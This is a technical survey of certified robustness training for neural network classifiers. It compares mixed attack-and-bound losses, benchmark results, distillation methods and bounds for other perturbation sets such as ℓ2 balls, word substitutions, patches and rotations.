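Multi-neuron relaxations do have an advantage if one may rewrite the network. Mao and colleagues prove that for every ReLU network and every convex polytope of inputs, there is another network that computes the same function on the polytope and for which the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. Their proof adds layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum, which must be known in advance, so it gives no practical method. For the maximum of several numbers between 0 and 1, they give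 a construction that doesn't require knowing these values. With two numbers, it is the same network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), but the relaxation also includes the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which lowers the upper bound from 1.5 to the exact value of 1.

They suggest that training on multi-neuron relaxations may therefore work better than training on triangle relaxations, but leave practical algorithms to future work. Multi-neuron relaxations take considerably more computation, and the theorems don't guarantee that gradient descent can minimise the resulting loss.

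## Losses that mix attacks with bounds, and current results

Interval bounds overestimate the worst-case loss, and training on them lowers clean accuracy. Verifiers can rarely certify networks trained on PGD examples, which underestimate that loss. Since 2020, the most successful training losses have combined an attack with a bound. Such a loss can fall below the worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't guarantee robustness, and a separate verifier has to produce the certificates after training.

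### Certificates from a verifier instead of the loss

A certificate depends only on the finished weights, so an unsound training loss can't cause a false one. At worst, it produces a network that the verifier can certify on few inputs.

Researchers now usually run a complete verifier on the trained network. It starts with linear bounds and splits unstable neurons into cases only if those bounds fail to certify the image. It stops when every case has a positive bound, when it finds an attack, or when it reaches the time limit, often 600 to 1,000 seconds per image. An image counts as uncertified if the verifier times out.

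Splitting raises certified accuracy most at small radii. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* collects figures for CIFAR-10 networks trained with MTL-IBP, a mixed loss described below. At a radius of 2/255, certified accuracy was 51.35% with CROWN's linear bounds and 63.24% with a complete verifier that uses splitting. At 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%.

### Attacks on hidden layers

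Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, brought the verifier's relaxation into adversarial training. Their method is COLT, short for convex layerwise adversarial training. Split the network into early layers h and later layers g, so that the scores are g(h(x)). COLT encloses everything h can output on the ball in a convex set C(x) and runs PGD inside that set, looking for

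max over z ∈ C(x) of L(g(z), y).

It then trains g on the point z that PGD finds. This point may not correspond to any real image, but such points make verification fail, so training on them makes the network easier to certify. The set C(x) is a zonotope, the kind of region Wong and Kolter's parallel lines produce. Training starts with attacks on the image itself and moves inward one layer at a time, freezing the weights of the layers already passed.

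The true maximum over C(x) is at least the robust loss, because C(x) contains every reachable value. PGD may not find this maximum, so COLT's loss can be above or below the robust loss.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, COLT reached 60.5% certified accuracy and 78.4% clean accuracy, compared with 54.0% and 71.5% for the best concurrent results. Balunovic and Vechev warn on their code page that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days.

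*TAPS* (2023) replaces the zonotope with the interval box from IBP and trains both parts of the network together. It stops propagating intervals partway through the network, which avoids much of the error that IBP builds up with depth. PGD then searches the box separately for each rival class. PGD tends to underestimate the loss, which partly cancels the overestimate from the intervals.

For example, suppose the early layers produce a value u that lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but IBP gives the range −1 to 1. The later layers compute |u| as ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). The true maximum of |u| is 0.5. IBP through the whole network gives an upper bound of 2, while an attack that searches the box from −1 to 1 finds at most 1.

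Training h requires the derivative of the attack point with respect to the interval endpoints, which is not well defined for PGD. TAPS instead uses a "gradient connector" to supply artificial gradients at the boundary between the two parts.

### A small box around the attack

*Certified Training* (2022) introduced SABR, which passes intervals through the entire network but starts from a much smaller box. PGD looks for a harmful input x′, and IBP then bounds the loss on a box of radius τ around it. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) gives the loss as

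L_SABR = max over x′ ∈ B(x, ε − τ) of L_IBP(x′, y, τ),

where B(x, r) is the ℓ∞ ball of radius r around x, and PGD again approximates the maximum. Keeping x′ within ε − τ of the original image ensures that the small box stays inside the perturbation set.

SABR's intervals start narrower, so they accumulate less error, but the loss does not cover points outside the small box. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also shrinks the interval by a constant factor after every ReLU, further reducing the influence of the bounds. Training took about seven hours on CIFAR-10.

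### Weighted mixes

MTL-IBP is simpler. It adds the two losses with a weight γ between 0 and 1:

L_MTL = (1 − γ) · L_PGD + γ · L_IBP.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) defines the family to which MTL-IBP belongs. A loss is expressive if it equals the attack loss at γ = 0 and the sound upper bound at γ = 1, and rises continuously from one to the other in between. CC-IBP mixes the margins before computing the loss:

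L_CC = L( −[(1 − γ) · m(x_adv) + γ · b], y ),

where m(x_adv) contains the margins at the attack point and b the interval lower bounds. It is expressive because each entry of b is at most the corresponding margin at x_adv, so the mixture always lies between the two. A third version, Exp-IBP, multiplies the losses: L_PGD^(1−γ) · L_IBP^γ. SABR also belongs to the family, with γ = τ/ε.

In the network with two hidden units at ε = 0.5, one gradient step from the clean input finds the exact worst margin of 0.5, while the interval bound is −0.25. For SABR with γ = 0.2, the small box has radius 0.1 and its centre moves to (0.5, −0.15) to stay inside the ball. The hidden inputs then range over [0.15, 0.55] and [0.45, 0.85], so the bound on the margin is 0.15 − 0.85 + 1 = 0.3.

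| Loss | Margin used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alone (exact here) | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Exp-IBP, γ = 0.2 | – | 0.530 |
| CC-IBP, γ = 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.533 |
| MTL-IBP, γ = 0.2 | – | 0.544 |
| SABR, γ = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| COLT, attack after the hidden layer | 0.156 | 0.618 |
| TAPS, split after the hidden layer | −0.25 | 0.826 |
| IBP | −0.25 | 0.826 |

TAPS has no advantage over IBP here because only one linear layer follows the split, and IBP is exact for a single linear layer applied to a box.

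When the attack fails, the mixed losses can fall below the true robust loss. If PGD gets stuck at (0, 0), as in the first section, MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.416 and SABR gives 0.403, while the true robust loss is 0.474.

### CTBench

Papers on certified training often copied earlier methods' results from the original publications, even though the verifiers, time limits and training schedules differed. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) reimplemented the main methods in one library and trained them all on the same seven-layer convolutional network. They tuned the settings of every method and certified the trained networks with the same verifier, MN-BaB.

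Mao and colleagues also corrected errors in existing code. Several implementations handled batch normalisation badly, for instance by changing its mean and variance between the clean and adversarial parts of a single training step. Networks trained with published settings often overfitted, so the researchers increased the ℓ1 penalty on the weights until training and validation performance roughly matched.

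Each cell below gives clean, certified and attack accuracy in per cent. Attack accuracy is 100% minus the attack error, which is measured with PGD and the verifier's own attack. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64 colour images.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 / 98.27 | 98.54 / 93.80 / 94.30 | 67.49 / 55.99 / 56.10 | 48.51 / 35.28 / 35.48 | 26.77 / 19.82 / 19.84 |
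| CROWN-IBP | 98.94 / 98.21 / 98.23 | 98.48 / 93.90 / 94.29 | 67.60 / 57.11 / 57.28 | 48.25 / 32.59 / 32.77 | 28.44 / 22.14 / 22.31 |
| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 / 98.47 | 98.66 / 93.68 / 94.46 | 77.86 / 63.61 / 65.56 | 52.71 / 35.34 / 36.11 | 30.58 / 20.96 / 21.16 |
| TAPS | 99.16 / 98.52 / 98.58 | 98.56 / 93.95 / 94.66 | 74.44 / 61.27 / 62.62 | 49.96 / 35.25 / 35.69 | 28.64 / 21.58 / 21.71 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 / 98.44 | 98.74 / 93.90 / 94.55 | 78.82 / 64.41 / 67.69 | 54.28 / 35.41 / 36.02 | 35.97 / 27.73 / 28.49 |

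With ordinary training, the same architecture reaches a clean accuracy of 99.50% on MNIST, 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is therefore 37 points lower than with ordinary training, and it certifies only about a third of the images.

The mixed losses help at the small radii on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. At 8/255, MTL-IBP certifies only 13 more of the 10,000 test images than IBP, but its clean accuracy is almost six percentage points higher.

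The gap between certified and attack accuracy is the share of images that the verifier could neither certify nor break. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this gap is 0.11% for IBP and 3.28% for MTL-IBP, whose networks are harder to verify. The MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy could rise to at most 67.69%, if all the unresolved images were safe.

Mao and colleagues also measured propagation tightness, the ratio of the size of the smallest possible output box to the size of the box IBP computes. At the small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest tightness, close to 0. This fits the finding that COLT works well at 2/255 without tight intervals. At the larger radii, tightness was generally much higher and had no clear relation to certified accuracy.

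The methods tend to fail on the same images. Of the MNIST test images, 9,180 were certified by all six networks at ε = 0.3, and 452 by none. If the networks failed independently, one would expect these counts to be 6,816 and practically zero. Some images seem to be hard for every method, so combining the networks would probably help little.

### How fair tuning shrank the gains

IBP's published certified error on MNIST at ε = 0.3 was 8.15% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best newer method. When CTBench tuned both methods, the difference fell to 2.48%. Almost every method improved on its published result, but the old baselines often had more room to improve because nobody had tuned them for years.

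Each method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one network per method partly compares how their authors chose to balance the two. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, from June 2026, instead ran an automated search with 300 trials per method on each benchmark. It kept the Pareto front, the networks that no other network from the search beats on one accuracy without doing worse on the other.

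The table gives MTL-IBP's certified accuracy minus IBP's, in percentage points. The last column compares the highest certified accuracies among the configurations that the 2026 study tabulates.

| Setting | Original publications | CTBench | 2026 retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 | −0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 9.07 |

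Training the same configuration with three random seeds gave standard deviations of up to 0.5 points. Given this variation, MTL-IBP does certify more images than IBP at the small radii, but there is no evidence that it does so at the two larger radii.

Retuning CROWN-IBP gave the most surprising result. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its clean accuracy rose from CTBench's 67.60% to 76.33% and its certified accuracy from 57.11% to 60.94%. One important setting was the gradual shift from the clean loss to the certified loss, which later work had dropped as unnecessary. At 8/255, all four methods in the main comparison (IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP) had networks on the combined Pareto front. The study concludes that progress at this radius has stalled.

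These results probably all overstate performance on new images, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test set. The 2026 study did the same for comparability, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held out as a validation set. The resulting fronts were worse everywhere at radius 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop.

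Verification is also slow. At 2/255, certifying the selected MTL-IBP networks took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut the time to 208 hours and left the final Pareto front unchanged.

### Adversarial training has higher clean accuracy

CTBench includes networks trained only on attacks, using either PGD or EDAC, a newer adversarial training method. The table gives their clean accuracy and their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks.

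| Setting | PGD training, clean / attack | EDAC, clean / attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% / 98.97% | 99.58% / 98.95% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% / 93.83% | 99.51% / 95.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% / 72.41% | 89.18% / 72.42% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.71% / 35.93% | 78.95% / 42.48% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% / 33.16% | 46.79% / 33.16% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the MTL-IBP network's clean accuracy is about ten points lower than the EDAC network's, and its accuracy under attack is about five points lower. At 8/255, the gaps are about 25 and six points. At that radius, the SABR and MTL-IBP networks are slightly more accurate under attack than the PGD-trained network, while the IBP, CROWN-IBP and TAPS networks are slightly less accurate. All five are less accurate under attack than the EDAC network.

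CTBench lists the certified accuracy of all the adversarially trained networks as approximately zero, but it tested only ten images per network, and the verifier certified none of them within 1,000 seconds each. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* tests similar PGD-trained networks on 500 images and reports certified accuracy of 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, zero on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 17.4% on TinyImageNet. Certified accuracy is therefore close to zero on CIFAR-10 but may not be on TinyImageNet. Many of the uncertified images withstand every attack tried.

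### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two papers from 2026 try to keep more of adversarial training's accuracy through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher is trained with PGD and has the same architecture as the student.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* compares the student's features with the teacher's, where features are the activations just before the last layer. Its method, CC-Dist, takes the CC-IBP loss and adds a penalty on the largest squared distance between the student's features anywhere in the ball and the teacher's features on the clean image. This maximum is again too hard to compute, so CC-Dist mixes the student's features at an attack point with interval bounds on those features, using the same weight γ as in the loss.

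The paper reports averages over six training runs, with 95% confidence intervals for the certified accuracies:

| Setting | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51 ± 0.25% | 64.43 ± 0.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89 ± 0.39% | 35.05 ± 0.50% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45 ± 0.24% | 27.61 ± 0.21% |
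| ImageNet, 64 × 64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56 ± 0.15% | 14.12 ± 0.19% |

The gains are small but consistent, except in certified accuracy at 8/255. On the reduced ImageNet, both methods certify more than twice the share of images that Gowal and colleagues' IBP network certified in 2018.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* compares output probabilities instead. The loss of its method, AD-CERT, is

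(1 − γ) · KL( P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv) ) + γ · L_IBP,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities at the attack point are from the teacher's on the clean image. The derivative of the KL term with respect to each student score is simply the student's probability for that class minus the teacher's. The term therefore acts like adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the single correct label.

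This gives the student a finite target margin. If the teacher assigns 80% to the correct class and 10% to a rival, the KL term is smallest when the student's margin over that rival is log(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.08. Cross-entropy with the correct label, by contrast, keeps falling as the margin grows. The KL term is no longer a lower bound on the robust loss, so AD-CERT does not meet the definition of an expressive loss.

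AD-CERT reaches 65.08% certified and 79.21% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% and 53.69% at 8/255, and 28.19% and 40.06% on TinyImageNet. Its certified accuracy is higher than that of the ReLU networks in CTBench in all three settings. The TinyImageNet tests covered values of the weight γ from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As γ fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

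With the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT certified 65.20% at 2/255 and CC-Dist certified 59.80%. But the settings had been tuned for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist had originally reached about 64.5%, so most of the 5.4-point difference may reflect tuning or the choice of teacher.

The retuning study, published the same month, also casts doubt on how much distillation adds. Its best MTL-IBP network, trained without a teacher, reached 30.67% certified accuracy and 39.75% clean accuracy on TinyImageNet. Its certified accuracy was about 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's, with almost the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT leads the best retuned networks by about half a point at each radius. Nobody has yet tuned the distillation methods with the same automated search, so they may improve too.

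### Certified losses for resistance to attacks

Training on one-step attacks takes little compute, but Mądry and colleagues found that it can leave a network with no resistance to PGD, a failure researchers call catastrophic overfitting. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tested whether a certified training loss can prevent it. They judged the networks by their accuracy under attack, not by certificates.

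Catastrophic overfitting occurs in networks that are far from linear around the training images. Training with multi-step attacks makes networks more nearly linear there and also lowers their IBP loss, even though it uses no intervals. Adding the IBP loss to one-step training might therefore also make networks more nearly linear, with less computation than multi-step attacks require.

Exp-IBP prevented catastrophic overfitting in common test settings when tuned to do so. In a few settings, it matched or beat training with five-step PGD while using only one-step attacks. The results were better with shallower networks and longer training. At large radii on CIFAR-10, even training with pure IBP gave more robustness to attacks than ten-step PGD training in some of these settings.

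De Palma and colleagues also propose ForwAbs, a penalty that imitates the effect of the IBP loss but takes less computation, requiring only one extra evaluation of the network. ForwAbs also prevented catastrophic overfitting. So certified training does not always lower accuracy under attack, but these gains depend on the architecture and schedule, and a strong adversarial training method usually still does better in the CTBench figures.

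### Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing

Other certified defences do not use relaxations. SortNet, which has no ReLU layers, is built so that changing every pixel by at most ε changes each score by at most ε. No margin can fall by more than 2ε, so a single evaluation certifies any correctly classified image whose margins all exceed 2ε. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that SortNet certifies 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 54.84% clean accuracy. That certified accuracy is higher than for any ReLU network described here, but SortNet certifies only 56.94% at 2/255, and 18.18% on TinyImageNet. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and returns the most common label. If that label's true probability under the noise is at least p > 1/2, no change of ℓ2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer,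 where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Because p can only be estimated by sampling, the certificate has a small, chosen probability of being wrong. It also applies to the vote, not to the underlying network. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. The corners of an ℓ∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 image are 0.43 away at 2/255 and 1.74 away at 8/255, so this certificate would cover only the smaller ball. Smoothing works best for ℓ2 perturbation sets, and its certified accuracies there are not comparable with the ℓ∞ figures above.

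## Building the loss for other perturbation sets

Almost all the results so far concern ℓ∞ balls, but only a small part of each calculation depends on that choice. Training against another perturbation set requires knowing the maximum of a linear function of the input over that set.

### Where the set enters

In Wong and Kolter's linear bound J, the bias term and the penalty for unstable units have the same form for every set. The set itself appears in the step that picks the worst input. For a general set S, that step contributes −h(ν̂₁), where

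h(g) = max over z in S of g·z.

The function h is the support function of S. For a norm ball of radius ε around x, h(g) = g·x + ε‖g‖\*, where ‖g‖\* is the dual norm. This gives the two input terms in J.

The same function gives the pre-activation bounds. A first-layer unit with weights w and bias b has upper bound u = h(w) + b and lower bound ℓ = −h(−w) + b. For later layers, the calculation is the same, with the gradients of the simplified network in place of w. IBP uses h only for the first layer.

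Wong and colleagues note in their proof that the method works for any perturbation set over which this maximum can be bounded. Overestimating h loosens the bound but keeps it sound. The table gives how much h(g) exceeds g·x. The "gain" of pixel i is the most that g·x can increase when that pixel is set to a value between 0 and 1, which is gᵢ(1 − xᵢ) if gᵢ is positive and |gᵢ|xᵢ if it is negative.

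| Perturbation set | Amount added to g·x |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball of radius ε | ε‖g‖₁ |
| ℓ2 ball of radius ε | ε‖g‖₂ |
| Same brightness shift, at most ε, for every pixel | ε\|Σgᵢ\| |
| Any k pixels, set to any values | sum of the k largest gains |
| A square patch at any location | largest sum of gains inside one patch |
| A list of alternatives p₁, p₂, … | largest g·(p_m − x), or 0 if all are negative |

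For a union of sets, such as several norm balls at once, h is the largest of the separate values.

A linear function has the same maximum on a set as on its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, so the linear bound always covers the whole hull. A ball is already convex, so its hull adds no points. For a list of separate words, however, the hull adds blends of words that no text contains, and the bound covers those too.

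A perturbation set can also be larger than necessary. Wong and Kolter's ball includes images with negative pixel values, which no image file would contain. In the network with two hidden units, excluding negative values restricts x₂ to between 0 and 0.75 and raises the exact worst-case margin at ε = 0.5 from 0.5 to 1.

In the semidefinite bound of Raghunathan and colleagues, the perturbation set determines which norm of the gradient to maximise. For an ℓ∞ ball this is the ℓ1 norm, each coordinate of the auxiliary vector t ranges from −1 to 1, and the relaxation allows each diagonal entry of P that belongs to t to be as large as 1. For an ℓ2 ball it is the ℓ2 norm, t has length at most 1, and those diagonal entries must add up to at most 1. For sets whose possible changes differ from input to input, such as word substitutions, one computation per pair of classes would no longer cover every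 input, so the bound would lose its main advantage.

### The example in an ℓ2 ball

The two-unit network and the input, (0.5, 0.25), are the same as before, but the attacker can now move the input anywhere within an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. Each hidden unit's weights have ℓ2 length √2, so its pre-activation can move by 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.707 in either direction, compared with 1 for the ℓ∞ ball. The pre-activation bounds are now [0.043, 1.457] and [−0.457, 0.957], so the first unit is always on and only the second is unstable.

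The second unit's slope is 0.957/1.414 ≈ 0.677. The backward pass gives ν = (−1, 0.677) and ν̂₁ = (−0.323, −1.677), whose ℓ2 length is 1.708. The four terms are:

- bias: 1
- input term: 0.581
- −ε‖ν̂₁‖₂: −0.854
- penalty for the unstable unit: −0.309

They add up to a certified margin of 0.418. No other slope would improve it, because the only unit with a free slope has become stable.

| Method | ℓ∞ ball, ε = 0.5 | ℓ2 ball, ε = 0.5 |
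|---|---|---|
| Exact worst margin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 0.293 | 0.5 |
| Linear bound, fixed slope | 0.156 | 0.418 |
| Interval bound | −0.25 | 0.086 |

The exact value stays at 0.5 because the worst input, (0.5, −0.25), changes only one pixel and so lies in both balls. All three bounds improve because the ℓ2 ball excludes the corners of the square, where both pixels change by the full 0.5. Enclosing the ℓ2 ball in a box first would reproduce the ℓ∞ column, so the first layer's bounds have to be computed with the set's own support function before any boxing.

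### Does certified training exist for other norms?

Wong and colleagues trained certified networks for ℓ2 balls by replacing the ℓ1 norm in the linear bound with the ℓ2 norm and the Cauchy random vectors with Gaussian ones. They used the same architectures as for ℓ∞. Seven years later, Mao and colleagues nonetheless restricted CTBench to ℓ∞ balls on the grounds that no scalable deterministic certified training algorithm exists for other norms.

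| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Network | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | Small, exact bound in training | 11.86% | 56.48% |
| | Small | 13.11% | 56.32% |
| | Large | 11.88% | 55.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Small | 44.72% | 53.73% |
| | Large | 40.24% | 49.40% |
| | Residual | 38.80% | 48.04% |

The radii were chosen so that each ℓ2 ball has about the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 on MNIST or 2/255 on CIFAR-10, using the conversion ε₂ = ε∞√(d/π). The CIFAR-10 radius follows from this formula only if d is the number of pixels (1,024), not the number of colour values (3,072). MNIST images of different digits are at least 3.24 apart in ℓ2 distance, so balls of radius 1.58 around them do not overlap. The high error on MNIST therefore doesn't come from images that lie in the balls of two classes.

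The residual network has over 100,000 hidden units, and its certified error is close to the 46.11% that the same architecture reached for the ℓ∞ ball. The comparison shows that the linear bound could be trained for ℓ2 at every network size it could handle for ℓ∞. It is weak evidence of which norm is easier, because two sets of equal volume need not be equally hard.

Murray's networks were trained for a Lipschitz bound in ℓ2. Their certificates are deterministic and, before allowing for rounding, covered about 95% of MNIST images and 36% of CIFAR-10 images.

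CTBench's statement is therefore too strong, though it is more defensible as a description of the methods in the benchmark, which all rely on interval bounds. A box describes an ℓ∞ ball exactly, but an ℓ2 ball keeps its shape only up to the first layer. CTBench has no ℓ2 experiments, so it doesn't show whether mixing attacks with bounds would help as much for ℓ2 balls as it does at small ℓ∞ radii.

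### Word substitutions

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained text classifiers against an attacker who may replace every word with a similar one. Each word has up to eight substitutes, chosen by their closeness to it in a set of word vectors that keeps opposites far apart. The median film review from IMDB, one of their two datasets, has 10³¹ possible variants, and one review has 10²⁷¹.

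Replacing each word and its synonyms with a single symbol would make a classifier immune to synonym substitutions, but chains of similar words connect unrelated ones. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 would end up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Jia and colleagues instead enclosed the set in a box. The network represents each word as a vector. For each position in the text, they took the smallest and largest value of each coordinate among the allowed words, then used IBP to propagate these intervals through the network. They derived new interval rules for multiplication and softmax so that the method covers recurrent and attention-based networks as well as convolutional ones.

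The box is loose because it treats the coordinates of a word vector as independent. If the only two possible vectors are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the difference between the coordinates is always 0, but the box allows anything from −1 to 1. Jia and colleagues therefore passed each word vector through a small trainable layer before drawing the box, so that training could move the vectors to where a box fits them well. Without this layer, or with the box drawn before it, no convolutional network was certified robust on more than 52.2% of the development reviews.

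The table shows the convolutional network's results on 1,000 IMDB test reviews. The attack is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate texts.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered texts added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| On the interval bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true robust accuracy of the last network lies between 74.2% and 75.0%, so the interval bound is nearly exact for it. Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. The network also fitted its training data poorly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Computing the certificates took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

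### A limited number of substitutions

An attacker who may change only a few symbols needs a different encoding, because the box also covers texts in which every symbol has changed. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) allowed up to δ substitutions of words or characters. They took each text that differs from the original in one place and multiplied the difference by δ. Their perturbation set is the convex hull of the resulting points and the original, which they call a simplex.

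This hull contains every text with up to δ changes. If x is the original text and p₁, p₂ and so on are the texts with a single change, then making changes 1 to δ together gives x + Σ(p_m − x), the average of the δ stretched points x + δ(p_m − x). With fewer changes, x takes the remaining weight in the average. Bounding the first layer then requires only its value at each stretched point, and later layers use ordinary interval bounds.

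The simplex is loose because it can count the most damaging substitution δ times. Suppose δ = 3 and a text has 20 positions, each of which can raise a hidden unit's input by 1. The true maximum increase is 3, the simplex also gives 3, and a box gives at least 20. But if one position can add 5, two can add 1 each and the rest can add nothing, the true maximum is 7 and the simplex gives 15, while a box could give as little as 7. For a first-layer unit, the exact maximum is the sum of the δ largest gains from different positions, which takes little more computation.

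Because the set is finite, Huang and colleagues could check every variant in small cases, which is impossible for a ball of real-valued pixels. The following results are for film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with up to three typing errors, each replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key. One sentence had 1,436,026 variants. The attack, HotFlip, uses gradients to choose its substitutions.

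| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| On HotFlip examples | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| On the interval bound | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The network trained on HotFlip examples was slightly more accurate under attack than the one trained on the bound, but its accuracy was 49 percentage points lower when every variant was checked. This is strong evidence for Raghunathan and colleagues' objection that training on an attack can favour weights for which the attack fails. The effect was much smaller for synonyms, where the HotFlip-trained network had a true robust accuracy of 74.6% and the network trained on the bound had 76.5%. The synonym sets are also much smaller, with at most 5,136 variants for three changes.

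Ordinary word vectors can place synonyms far apart, which makes the simplex large. With vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together, IBP certified up to 33.2% more examples, even for a normally trained network.

All these networks are shallow. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tested IBP with BERT, a much deeper language model, but could not report any certified accuracy because the intervals become too loose at that depth.

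### Patches and scattered pixels

Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can change a small part of the image in any way, but nothing outside it. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) began *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* by testing two existing defences that try to find and suppress the patch before classification. They used ImageNet images with a 42 × 42 pixel patch in a corner, covering about 2% of the image. Accuracy was 78% and 56% under an attack that ignored the defence, but fell to 14% and 13% when the attack took the defence into account.

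For a patch at a known location, the set is a box in which pixels inside the patch range from 0 to 1 and all others stay fixed. But the attacker also chooses the location, and a single box covering every location would let every pixel take any value. Chiang and colleagues instead run IBP once for each location and, for each rival class, take the smallest margin bound across locations. This adds no looseness beyond that of the interval bounds.

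An n × n patch fits into an m × m image at (m − n + 1)² locations, or 784 for a 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image. Checking every location is acceptable for a test set but too slow for training, so Chiang and colleagues proposed two losses that are faster to compute. One uses a small random selection of locations. The other trains a second network, a U-net, to predict the margin bound at every location for every class. This loss then uses one location per class, sampled to favour those with bad predicted margins, so CIFAR-10 needs ten passes instead of 784.

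Both losses leave out most locations, so neither is an upper bound on the robust loss. As with the mixed losses, this affects only how well training works, because the final certificate covers every location. The certificate also covers patches of any other shape that fit inside the square.

*PatchCleanser* (2021) says that this defence requires a lot of computation to train and does not scale to large models or high-resolution images. The paper also describes several later certified defences that rely on special architectures or on masking parts of the image.

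Chiang and colleagues also treat an attacker who may change any k pixels, anywhere in the image. Their first-layer bound adds the k largest absolute weights to the unit's clean input, and the other layers use plain intervals. This assumes that each pixel can move by a full 1 in either direction. The gains in the table above are tighter because they account for the fact that a black pixel can't become darker and a white one can't become lighter. For a unit with negative weights on a black background, their formula includes an increase that can't happen.

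### Rotations and other geometric changes

An attacker who may rotate an image by up to ten degrees chooses only the angle, but the rotation changes almost every pixel. As *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains, geometric changes lack the simple formula for the set of possible images that patches and ℓ∞ balls have. After a rotation, each new pixel falls between old ones, so the software computes its value as a weighted average of the neighbouring old pixels.

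A box around a set of shifted images can also contain images that no shift produces. Suppose a row of three pixels has values 0, 1 and 0, and is shifted to the right by t, between 0 and 1. The second pixel becomes 1 − t and the third becomes t, so they always add up to 1. The box gives each of these pixels a separate interval from 0 to 1, which allows their sum to be anything from 0 to 2.

There are two ways to reduce this error. DeepG, a verifier that Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, tracks how the pixels depend on the parameters. It bounds each pixel's value above and below by linear functions of the angle or shift, and passes these bounds to DeepPoly. In the example, both pixels are already linear in t, so their sum stays exactly 1.

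When the dependence is curved, the lines must be sound for every angle, not only for those tested. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) describes DeepG as a mixture of sampling, linear optimisation and Lipschitz optimisation. The Lipschitz optimisation makes the bound sound. If the distance between a pixel's value and the line changes by at most L per degree, and the samples are Δ degrees apart, the line can be wrong between samples by at most LΔ/2 more than at the nearest sample. The 2024 method replaces each line with a piecewise linear bound, which follows the curve more closely.

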